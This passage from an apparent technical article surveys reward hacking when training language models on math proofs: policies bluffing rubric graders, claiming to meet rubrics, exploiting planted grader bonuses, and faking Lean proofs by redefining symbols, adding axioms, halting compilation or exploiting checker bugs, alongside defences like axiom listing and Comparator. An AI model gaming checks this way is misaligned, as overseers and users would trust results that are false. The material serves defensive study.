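A one-point difference in score can change which solutions training reinforces. If the three solutions are grouped with the full AM-GM proof, which gets 7, the mean is 3.5 points and the standard deviation is 2.5. GRPO then gives the proof an advantage of +1.4, solution A +0.2, solution C −0.2 and solution B −1.4. The update makes solution A, which is confident despite its gap, more likely, and solution C, which admits its gap, less likely. A strict pass-or-fail judge would have accepted only the proof and given the other three the same advantage, about −0.58.

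Judging errors make the difference larger. A judge that accepts "by symmetry" as a proof gives solution A all 7 points, but it is unlikely to make that mistake with solution C, which states the gap. If the judge makes this mistake with solution A 38% of the time, which was GPT-5.2 Pro's false-positive rate in QEDBench, solution A averages 4 + 0.38 × 3 = 5.14 points.

Language models have written rubrics with a much stronger bias of this kind. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected non-mathematical tasks that demand a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. One asked for a single percentage, with no hedging, for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The supplied documents reported no prevention trials, so an honest answer has to explain that they support no such number. A rubric from one of Anthropic's Sonnet models gave full credit on one criterion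 for "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no trials. A second model, told to maximise the score, answered 0.0% and got 100 out of 100, while the honest answer got 36.

Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 such tasks. Depending on the model that wrote the rubric, a dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of the tasks. This never happened on 45 of the hardest tasks with reference rubrics that stuck to what the evidence allowed, so the generated rubrics were at fault, not the tasks. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on the checker that decides which answers are dishonest. Changing only that checker raised the rate for one model's rubrics from 33.3% to 75.6%.

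### Why graders give partial credit

Pass-or-fail grading also has a drawback. If no attempt in a group is a complete proof, as can happen on a hard problem, the policy learns nothing from that group. With partial credit, a group of solution A, solution C and two copies of solution B still trains the policy to use the substitution.

Partial credit is only useful if a model can award it roughly as an expert would. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tests this with ProofBench, a dataset of 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, with 435 solutions from OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. The experts then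 marked the solutions from 0 to 7, using the scheme as a guide and giving credit for valid methods it didn't cover. When more than one expert marked a solution, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

One of the schemes is for a 2025 USAMO problem that asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. It gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that a related polynomial has two neighbouring coefficients equal to zero, and the last 2 for proving that the roots of such a polynomial can't all be real and different. It gives no points for working through particular examples or for naming a theorem without using it.

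The marking schemes made the graders much more accurate. With only the problem and the proof, o3's marks differed from the experts' by 1.68 points on average. A reference solution reduced the error to 1.33, a marking scheme to 1.07, and the two together to 0.96. Most of the improvement was on bad proofs. Without either document, o3 overmarked proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. The team's final grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both documents and takes the median mark, which reduces the error to 0.93.

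Some of that accuracy comes from using the same marking scheme as the experts. Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, and its marks moved further from the experts', even when the same model had written both schemes.

The team also tested whether ProofGrader could pick the best of several proofs. For each of 29 problems from 2025, o3 wrote 16 proofs, and experts marked all 464. A pass-or-fail version of o3 chose proofs that averaged 2.48 points, while ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14. Always choosing the proof with the highest expert mark would have averaged 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the pass-or-fail version and the best possible choices.

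A pass-or-fail judge can't rank the proofs it passes, and it rejects proofs that are nearly right. Ma and colleagues describe a solution to Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO that an expert marked 6 out of 7. A fine-grained grader also gave it 6, having found only a small arithmetic slip. A pass-or-fail judge found one incorrect inequality and one false side claim, and rejected the proof.

The 78% overstates what the finer scale achieved by itself, because the binary judges had at most a reference solution, whereas ProofGrader also had the marking scheme and five runs. Choosing among finished proofs also tests a grader less severely than training does, because o3 hadn't learned what ProofGrader rewards. A model trained against ProofGrader could learn to exploit its errors. Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions on which ProofGrader's runs had differed from the experts' marks, and found that it gave too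 many marks to solutions that mirrored the rubric's structure or used sophisticated machinery, even when their central claims were false.

### Rubrics against miracle steps

Mang and colleagues used rubrics to discourage the miracle steps they had found in a model trained only on final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, with criteria aimed at known faults. For example, a solution had to check that an operation was allowed before using it and prove a general rule instead of testing a few cases. A small model learned to imitate the 0-to-10 scores Gemini gave using these rubrics, and the small model's scores replaced the answer check as the reward.

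Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 cases to 50. Unverified assumptions, the category that includes solution A, fell much less, from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer derivations with more chances for mistakes. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems for which the model found at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

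Gemini also judged which solutions were sound in these comparisons, so both the training and the evaluation could have missed errors that Gemini fails to detect. The team found that Gemini's verdicts agreed well with human labels and did not favor the rubric-trained model. Of the solutions that scored a perfect 10 out of 10 on the rubric, 17.6% were still unsound.

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) applied rubric rewards to complete olympiad proofs. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then used reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems with seven-point marking schemes like ProofBench's. They used gpt-oss-20b as the judge during training and Gemini 3 Pro for the final evaluation. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 33.3% to 44.9% on ProofBench, but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on IMO-ProofBench, another proof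 benchmark.

An experienced evaluator on the team checked a sample of the proofs for reward hacking and found no clear evidence of it. The evaluator's assessment differed substantially from Gemini's on only one problem from the 2025 IMO, where the evaluator rejected a long calculation because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. The team doesn't consider this hacking, since other models had often tried similar calculations.

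This is the best evidence here that rubric rewards can work for proofs. The score on ProofBench rose under a judge the policy hadn't trained against, and tricks that work only on gpt-oss-20b wouldn't raise it. But only one person read the proofs, and only a sample of them, and the lack of progress on IMO-ProofBench suggests the improvement was uneven.

### Wrong marks and missing criteria

A rubric reward can be too high because the judge marks a criterion wrongly, or because the criteria leave out something that makes a proof valid. If a judge accepts "by symmetry" as a proof that abc cannot exceed 24³, a better judge would avoid the error. But suppose the second criterion had read "States that abc cannot exceed 24³". Even a perfect judge would then give all 7 points to a solution that states the bound with no reason. Somebody would have to rewrite the criterion, and the judge might still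 not apply the change. QEDBench's best judge barely changed its marks when the rubric changed.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both problems in medicine and science, not in mathematics. For each subject, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model once with the weak judge GPT-4o-mini and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 training steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 re-mark the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

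With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The policy was increasingly learning things that only its own judge would reward. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response left unstated, and in the remaining 29.4% it accepted a related but different claim. The proportions were almost the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes. Proof graders probably make similar mistakes. A criterion such as "proves the bound and gives a point that attains it"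 can lead a judge to award the points for half the work, so splitting it in two is safer. Naik and colleagues also saw small judges credit unstated content by supplying a missing justification themselves.

Better grading procedures can reduce wrong marks in mathematics. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7, then rate how fair the defences were over 16 rounds, returning more often to promising marks. When the model had a reference solution and a marking scheme, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's average overmarking from 1.38 points to 0.34 and Kimi-K2.5's from 2.15 to 0.20. But Kimi's individual marks were still poor. Their agreement with the human grades (kappa) rose only from 0.28 to 0.35, so the average fell mostly because marks that were too low began to offset marks that were too high.

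Even with the strong judge, the missing criteria did harm in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. The three frontier models compared medical answers from before and after that training run. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

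Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the weight went to including expected content, and less than 9% to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. Their evidence is a correlation, and the untrained model may have been preferred partly because its answers were shorter, though length matters less in a proof.

The imbalance itself carries over to mathematics. Every criterion in the example problem's marking scheme rewards something a proof should contain. But a proof is valid only if none of its steps is false, and nobody can list every possible false step in advance. The second criterion deals with this by using the word "proves", which requires the judge to check the argument for the bound as closely as it would without a rubric, and long proofs contain many such arguments.

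### Claiming to have met the rubric

The most blatant way to exploit a rubric is to claim that the response satisfies it. *OPD Before RL* (Wang et al.) reports this in a policy trained on science questions. The policy first learned to copy answers from a larger model that had seen the rubrics and been told to maximise the score, and then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

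After 600 steps, the policy mentioned the rubric or claimed that its answer was good in 75.2% of its responses, according to a keyword search. One question was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probabilities of a physical system's states, under a constraint on how close particles can be. The policy wrote that it had presented the derivation and that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave it full marks. A policy trained differently wrote out explicit formulas for the same question and got 0.648.

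By this stage, all eight responses had full marks in 41.2% of the groups. In those groups, the rubric score could no longer train the policy to resume writing derivations.

The team then had the same judge mark the flagged responses again, with instructions to ignore claims of correctness and to quote the text that met each criterion about content. A further check removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer. The second marking lowered the average score over all responses from 0.830 to 0.422, and the check lowered it to 0.404. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of making the judge quote from the effect of telling it to ignore claims of correctness.

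Requiring a judge to quote evidence would help less against solution A. This works when the derivation is missing, because the judge has nothing to quote. But a judge that accepts solution A's symmetry argument can quote it word for word as evidence for the bound.

Wang and colleagues got better results by changing the first stage of training. The policy wrote its own answers instead of copying the larger model's, and the larger model, which could see the rubric, supplied probabilities for each next word. After reinforcement learning, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of this policy's responses, and marking those again lowered the average score only from 0.894 to 0.889. This suggests that the first policy learned to vouch for itself from the answers it copied. It doesn't rule out subtler ways of gaining undeserved credit, because the judge re-marked only the responses that the search flagged.

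How soon a policy finds a weakness in its grader seems to depend on how often its responses trigger that weakness by chance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by planting weaknesses. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a response has a chosen feature, which may be certain words, a certain format, a blessing or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of the four features on both instruction-following and health-advice tasks.

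The policy began to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. The team thinks it never did in the other two because the favoured feature was too rare in those tasks for the policy to come across it. If so, the policy might have begun to exploit the bonus in a longer run. The exploits also hurt performance. The policy that earned a bonus for praising itself scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after the same training without a bonus.

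Exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers. In the instruction-following task, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful responses than in failures early in training, and the policy was exploiting them by step 116. Self-praise was more common in failures, and the policy began exploiting it only at step 478. Six cases are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds for proofs, phrases like "by symmetry" would be easy to exploit because they appear in so many good proofs.

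### Hiding criteria and capping scores

A policy can exploit a weak criterion partly because that criterion is part of the reward at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a new random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only some of the time, while a response that is better overall still scores higher. The method removes the same criteria for all responses to a prompt so that their scores stay comparable.

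The team trained Qwen models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each model's answers to a separate set of questions. The table shows Claude's scores for the largest model, averaged over steps 400 to 600, alongside the best score during the run. An overclaimed criterion is one that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected.

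| Training | Late score | Best score | Criteria overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 28.2 | 31.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine, about half hidden | 30.1 | 31.5 | 37.2% |
| Science, full rubric | 50.4 | 67.5 | 37.3% |
| Science, about half hidden | 57.4 | 69.8 | 29.5% |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a score of 67.5, ten points more than the late average with dropout. Knowing when to stop is hard because GPT-4o-mini's scores keep rising after the answers have begun to get worse, and using Claude instead costs at least 20 times as much per word.

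Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more of the rubric's content the policy has absorbed. With a weak judge, this measure always stopped improving within 100 training steps of the peak in the three frontier models' marks.

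Neither Yang and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues tested these methods on proofs, and dropout may not suit short marking schemes. Rubric Dropout always keeps at least three criteria, so it could hide only one of the four in the example scheme. Whenever it hid the criterion about proving the bound, solution A would get 4 points out of 4, the same as the real proof. Dropout also doesn't fix badly written criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore repairs defects in the rubric before training, and treats the two approaches as complementary.

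Another defence is to withhold credit for the rest of a solution when a key step fails. When Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in olympiad solutions, they let a gap in a fundamental step lower the score on other criteria too. In the example problem, the point for stating 1152 would then depend on proving the bound, so solutions A and C would tie at 3 points.

Many marking schemes cap the total score, but some caps have little effect. The scheme for the USAMO polynomial problem allows at most 5 points if the final lemma is flawed, but the lemma is worth 2 of the 7 points, so a solution that gets nothing for it can't score more than 5 anyway. The cap matters only when the judge would otherwise have given a point for part of the lemma. The marking schemes in *QED-Nano* also contain caps, but the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed. A grader described in *The Red Queen Gödel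 Machine* (2026) is much harsher. By default, it gives 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with a minor slip, 1 for substantial progress and 0 for anything less, and it may not give 6 if a major lemma is missing. Solutions A and C could get at most 1 point each under this grader, which removes the reward for bluffing but also most of the partial credit.

A milder rule for the example problem would give at most 2 points to any solution that asserts the bound without proving it. Solution A would drop from 4 points to 2, while solution C, which makes no such claim, would keep its 3. When both are grouped with the full proof and solution B, solution A's advantage would change from +0.2 to about −0.4 and solution C's from −0.2 to 0.

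The cap applies only if the judge notices that the proof is missing. If the judge fails to notice 38% of the time, solution A gets 7 points in those cases and 2 in the rest. Its average is 3.9, so bluffing still scores higher than solution C's 3 points. The honest solution would score higher only if the judge missed the gap less than 20% of the time.

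## Lean-based training and the loopholes around the kernel

Lean's kernel accepts only complete derivations, so it can't overlook the missing proof in solution A as a judge can. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, describe rewards from a proof assistant as "perfectly accurate" and free of reward hacking. That is nearly true of the kernel's verdict, but the reward comes from a harness, the software that builds a file around the model's proof, runs Lean on it and records a pass or a fail. Policies have learned to get a pass from the harness without proving the theorem.

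### From a formal statement to a reward

Training starts from a formal statement. For the example problem, the statement is that 1152 is an upper bound and that some allowed pair attains it. The file contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proof should go. If the file compiles, the statement is grammatical and every symbol in it is defined. The statement may still be false, or may mean something other than the original problem.

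The policy then writes a proof to replace the placeholder. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training run, which used GRPO. Each round sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems, or 8,192 in all. At this point a proof is only text and carries no guarantee.

Next, the harness puts the statement and the proof into one file, and Lean compiles it. Lean's elaborator, which works out what each symbol refers to and runs the tactics, is large and has bugs, so compiling without errors does not guarantee that the proof is correct.

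The kernel checks each proof object against Lean's environment, a record of everything that the file and its imports have defined, assumed or proved. If the kernel accepts a theorem, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in that record. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls the kernel the "trust boundary" because it is the only part of the process that provides mathematical certainty. That certainty doesn't extend to the record itself, which the submission may have changed.

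Finally, the harness applies its own rules, which may include searching the file for placeholders, checking that the theorem is still there, or listing the axioms the proof used. The reward is 1 if the proof passes every rule and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 therefore guarantees a real proof only if the rules cover every assumption that the kernel does not check.

With 8,192 proofs in a round, even a rare loophole soon turns up. If each proof had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting it, a round would contain at least one such proof with probability 1 − 0.9999⁸¹⁹², or about 56%. If the other 31 attempts at the same theorem failed, GRPO would give the exploiting proof an advantage of about +5.6, compared with +1 for a correct proof when half of its group succeeds.

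Because this reward gives no partial credit, Ulusan and colleagues tested whether language models could grade Lean proofs more finely. They built 250 pairs of a correct and an incorrect proof and showed each model every pair in both orders. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the correct proof both times for only 59.8% of the pairs. Newer models may do better, but a grader this inaccurate would reintroduce the errors Lean is supposed to remove.

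### How a file can compile without proving its theorem

Lean compiles a file that contains a placeholder and only issues a warning, because people often write long proofs in pieces. A harness can treat that warning as a failure. But if the placeholder is in a lemma that a theorem relies on, Lean's editor still shows the double check marks of a proved theorem beside it, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. Lean turns every placeholder into a use of an axiom called sorryAx, which proves any statement.

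A submission can also declare an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If it declared solution B's upper bound as an axiom, the false theorem would follow in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept the inference. An axiom unrelated to the theorem would also work if it introduced a contradiction, because a contradiction implies every statement. But a harness can't always refuse extra axioms, because some problems in the benchmark CombiBench use them (Rute, 2025).

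A third loophole is the text around the theorem. A theorem's meaning depends on the definitions and notation that come before it. Suppose a submission redefines "≤" so that it holds between any two real numbers. The theorem's wording stays the same but its meaning changes, so solution B's bound now has a valid proof, and the kernel correctly accepts it.

The fourth is the tactic native_decide, which proves claims by calculation. The kernel can do a calculation step by step, but this is slow. The tactic instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and records the result as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without checking. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and on the fast substitutes that programmers have written for some library functions. Each substitute must agree exactly with the definition it replaces.

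### LongCat-Flash-Prover

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) documents what a policy can do when it can edit the proof file. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, trained this 560-billion-parameter model to translate problems into Lean, sketch proofs and complete them. During reinforcement learning, the harness checked that the file compiled without errors or placeholders and that the target theorem was unchanged. The policy could edit everything else, because legitimate proofs often need extra imports and helper lemmas.

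Around the 80th training step, the share of proofs that passed jumped. The team investigated and found that the policy was cheating. The team sorted the policy's tricks into nine patterns and illustrated them on a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. Let S be a nonempty set of positive integers such that whenever n is in S, every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ is also in S. The task is to show that S contains every positive integer.

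One trick redefines divisibility so that every number divides every other, which turns the assumption about S into the statement that S contains every positive integer. Another works when the problem file defines 2025 separately, under a name such as "year". The submission changes that definition to 15, so the difference becomes 0, which every positive integer divides. A third tells Lean to stop reading before the theorem. The second check still finds the theorem's text in the file, but Lean never processes it.

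Other submissions declared false axioms, added a contradictory assumption that applied to the whole file, or defined new syntax that interfered with Lean's normal processing. Some switched off the check against circular definitions, which let the theorem be used in its own proof. The simplest trick was to replace the theorem with a trivial one of the same name, which the check on the target should catch.

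To repair the reward, the team wrote a program that breaks a Lean file into its grammatical parts and compares them with the original problem. The team then resumed training from step 80. To compare the two versions of the model, they generated proofs for 1,024 training problems with each and applied the checks in turn.

| Checks passed | Hacking model, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
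| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Structural check also passed | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The hacking model appears to be a much better prover on the first two checks because they count fakes as successes, and a fake works as well on a hard theorem as on an easy one. A model that writes honest proofs fails those checks on the theorems it can't prove. The structural check rejected 713 of the hacking model's 999 remaining proofs, compared with 203 of the other model's 702.

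The model trained with the repaired reward also produced more proofs that passed every check, 499 compared with the hacking model's 286, probably because the old reward gave the hacking model no incentive to look for real proofs, even of theorems it could prove. More training under the old reward would have done little to correct this, because LongCat's algorithm is a variant of GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group whose proofs all pass.

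The repaired reward had not removed the problem by step 96, when 29% of the proofs that passed the first two checks still failed the third. The policy may already have learned some of the tricks by step 80, and 16 steps may have been too few to unlearn them. The counts also depend on the accuracy of the structural check, which could reject a legitimate proof that happens to use a forbidden construction or miss a trick outside the nine patterns.

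The weak checks came from an existing open-source evaluation pipeline, so other provers' published scores may include similar fake proofs. The abrupt surge gave Meituan's team a clear warning, but they could easily have mistaken a slower rise for progress.

### The fault in apply?

In LongCat's case, Lean handled each file as designed. An earlier exploit relied on a fault in Lean, outside its kernel. The tactic "apply?" searches the library for lemmas that might finish a proof and suggests them to the user. When it can't finish the proof, it leaves a placeholder that Lean should warn about.

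Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that in Lean versions before 4.20.0, the warning could disappear when the placeholder coincided with a mismatch between universe levels, the ranks into which Lean sorts its types to avoid paradoxes. Lean then reported success for a theorem that had never gone through the ordinary kernel check.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to produce this combination. In May 2025, soon after the model's release, Rute reported in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025) that at least three of the model's published proofs depended on the fault. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems. The other two, from the 7-billion-parameter version, were for PutnamBench, a harder set drawn from the Putnam competition. DeepSeek had checked the proofs with Lean 4.9.0. Its harness would have found these three theorems missing if it had checked Lean's environment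 for each theorem after compiling.

A later audit found that the exploit can account for a large share of a model's apparent successes. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the 7-billion-parameter model on the 659 problems of PutnamBench. They first sampled complete proofs independently, then tried a tree search, which breaks a problem into subgoals and spends more attempts on the branches whose proofs compile. They used Lean 4.15.0, which still had the fault. Their server checked that each file compiled and looked for placeholders. They then listed the axioms used by each proof that passed and removed any proof that depended on sorryAx.

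| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

The audit removed 4 and 8 solutions from independent sampling, and 11 and 19 from tree search. Before the audit, quadrupling the number of independent samples seemed to solve five more problems, but it actually solved only one more. Tree search remained ahead after the audit, so its advantage was real.

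Because tree search favours branches that compile, it might steer a model towards an exploit. Vamshi and Yang don't claim that it did, and one run per setting is too little to tell. The fakes appeared with only one model and on one benchmark. Two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover, produced none, and the DeepSeek model produced none that compiled on miniF2F or on two sets of physics problems.

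### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits showed how far trust in compiled code can go wrong. Its article *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem and get the editor's check marks. The theorem is true, and Anthropic had announced a genuine Lean proof of 13 million lines, but the short version contains no number theory.

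It rests on a function that cuts a piece out of a string. If the piece is one byte long and starts astronomically far past the end of the string, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Lean's ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the piece was empty, while native_decide could prove that the same piece contained the original text. Together these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any theorem follows from that contradiction.

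Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. The fault was outside the kernel, and a list of the proof's axioms shows an extra one that names native_decide. But the fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, including version 4.15, which Meituan's team used. The nine patterns the team looked for don't include native_decide, and one of its published example sketches uses the tactic to confirm that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. That use is harmless, but it suggests that the repaired reward still accepted proofs that rely on the compiler.

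A policy would be unlikely to find such an obscure mismatch by random sampling, but it might find one by reasoning about Lean's source code. Trail of Bits discovered this one while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method.

Banning native_decide can produce false negatives, because valid proofs use it too. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Niels Voss recalls that the company Harmonic used the tactic in its proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded that they were fine. A harness with a strict ban would have rejected those proofs.

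### What each defence catches

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system. It classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, even if the policy that produced them had no bad intent. The defences examine different things, so the table lists which one catches each kind of exploit.

| What the submission does | What catches it |
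|---|---|
| Leaves a placeholder in a lemma that the proof uses | Axiom listing |
| Declares an extra axiom | Axiom listing |
| Relies on the result of compiled code | Axiom listing |
| Adds a theorem without sending it to the kernel | Replay through the kernel |
| Changes the theorem, a definition or the notation | Comparison with a trusted statement |
| Stops Lean before it reaches the theorem | Comparison with a trusted statement |
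| Runs code that tampers with the checker's files | A sandbox |

**Axiom listing** is a single command that reports every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas. Ordinary proofs use at most three standard axioms, which are harmless. Any other axiom is a reason to reject the proof or look closer. The command would have exposed the apply? proofs and the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But the harness must require a clean report rather than just check that no bad one appears, because a submission can make Lean stop before it reaches a listing command at the end of the file.

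The axiom listing can't reveal a changed definition, because a redefined "≤" is not an axiom. Hatfield (2026), in *zero-trust AI benchmark*, announced a test of AI systems on 297 formalized conjectures that were supposed to be unsolved. The harness treated warnings as errors, banned 19 words such as "sorry", and listed the axioms. Other Lean users pointed out that it could still pass a file that only appeared to prove its theorem, and Hatfield agreed to add stronger checks. The only success reported by then was disappointing for a different reason, which was that the statement was a mislabeled easy bound already in the literature.

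**Replay** deals with theorems that never reached the kernel. Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation and write a theorem directly into the environment. Voss recalls that Jannis Limperg used this in 2023 to prove a false statement without the axiom listing revealing it. lean4checker, probably a response to that case, takes the stored results of compilation and sends every proof through the kernel again, without running the tactics. This catches the inserted theorem but not a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and it relies on the stored files being well formed.

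**Comparing statements** requires a trusted file containing the theorem with a placeholder for its proof. SafeVerify compares this file with the submission after replaying both. According to the *SafeVerify* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, each theorem in the trusted file must appear in the submission with the same name and type, which is Lean's internal form of the statement. Each finished definition must also match, and the submission may use only the three standard axioms.

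Because SafeVerify compares internal forms, it can detect a change of meaning even if the theorem's wording is identical. In the example with "≤", the internal form records which definition of the symbol the theorem uses. An assumption added for the whole file shows up as an extra condition in the theorem. However, SafeVerify lets a submission rewrite a definition that calls an unfinished one, because it counts that definition as unfinished too. It also doesn't replay imported files by default, and it doesn't protect the computer from code that runs during compilation.

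**Comparator**, from the organization that develops Lean, combines these checks and adds a sandbox, a restricted space in which a program can change only certain files. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page, the tool compiles the trusted file and the submission in a sandbox and exports both in a plain format, so that it never loads the submission's compiled files. It then compares every definition that the theorem's statement depends on, checks the axioms against a permitted list, and replays the submission through the kernel. It can also use additional, independently written kernels in case one has a bug.

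Comparator's documented steps suggest that it would catch the apply? fault, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the fault as an example of something Comparator does not address. In a submission with this fault, the theorem is either missing from the environment or dependent on sorryAx, and Comparator should reject the submission in either case.

Comparator's guarantee still depends on a secure sandbox and a correctly written statement. It is weaker when the submission has to supply part of the statement. Suppose the trusted file for the example problem leaves the maximum as a definition to fill in. A submission could define it as "the largest value of xy(72 − 3x − 4y) in the allowed region" and prove that the expression reaches this value and never exceeds it. Comparator would accept the proof, although the number 1152 appears nowhere in it. The documentation therefore requires a further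 check, possibly by a person, whenever a submission fills in a definition.

A benchmark can reasonably run the full set of checks on every proof. Reservoir's *Lean Eval* counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution. Training involves checking many more proofs, so speed matters more. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, a checking service built for large volumes, assumes that the Lean environment behaves correctly, and its documentation recommends slower tools for untrusted code.

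A developer could use a fast check for the reward and run Comparator on a random sample of the proofs that pass. If 1% of the accepted proofs were fakes that only Comparator could catch, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one. That would reveal a new exploit before it caused a surge like the one in LongCat's training.

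## Bugs in the proof checkers themselves

Comparator blocks most of the ways to fool a harness, but it still relies on a kernel to reject invalid derivations, and a kernel is a program that can have bugs. A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement.

A single soundness bug can make every statement provable. Suppose a bug lets somebody prove that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by 1152 − 55296/49 gives 1152 = 55296/49, so solution B's wrong answer can be proved correct. Outside arithmetic, suppose that P and "not P" both have proofs, and let Q be any statement. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true. Since P is also false, Q must be true.

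Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof, and a rule that derives any statement from it. People who find a soundness bug therefore usually demonstrate it by proving False. A policy that learned to write such a proof could earn full reward on every theorem in its training set, including false ones.

### Small kernels and second opinions

Developers keep kernels small so that there is less code to get right. The proof assistant HOL Light is an extreme case, with a kernel of about 500 lines, according to a commenter on Hacker News.

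Lean's kernel also evaluates recursive functions and processes inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a natural number. The kernel generates an induction rule from each definition, and a wrong rule can lead to a contradiction.

Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, questions this design in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He argues that systems that keep proofs as objects, such as Lean, seem to end up with everything in the kernel. He notes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

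Keeping the proof objects lets a different program check them again. The best-known alternative kernel for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug. June 2026 slides from Lean (2026) present such disagreements as a way to find bugs that running either kernel alone would not reveal.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

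On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In nearly a century, nobody had proved the conjecture or found an exception.

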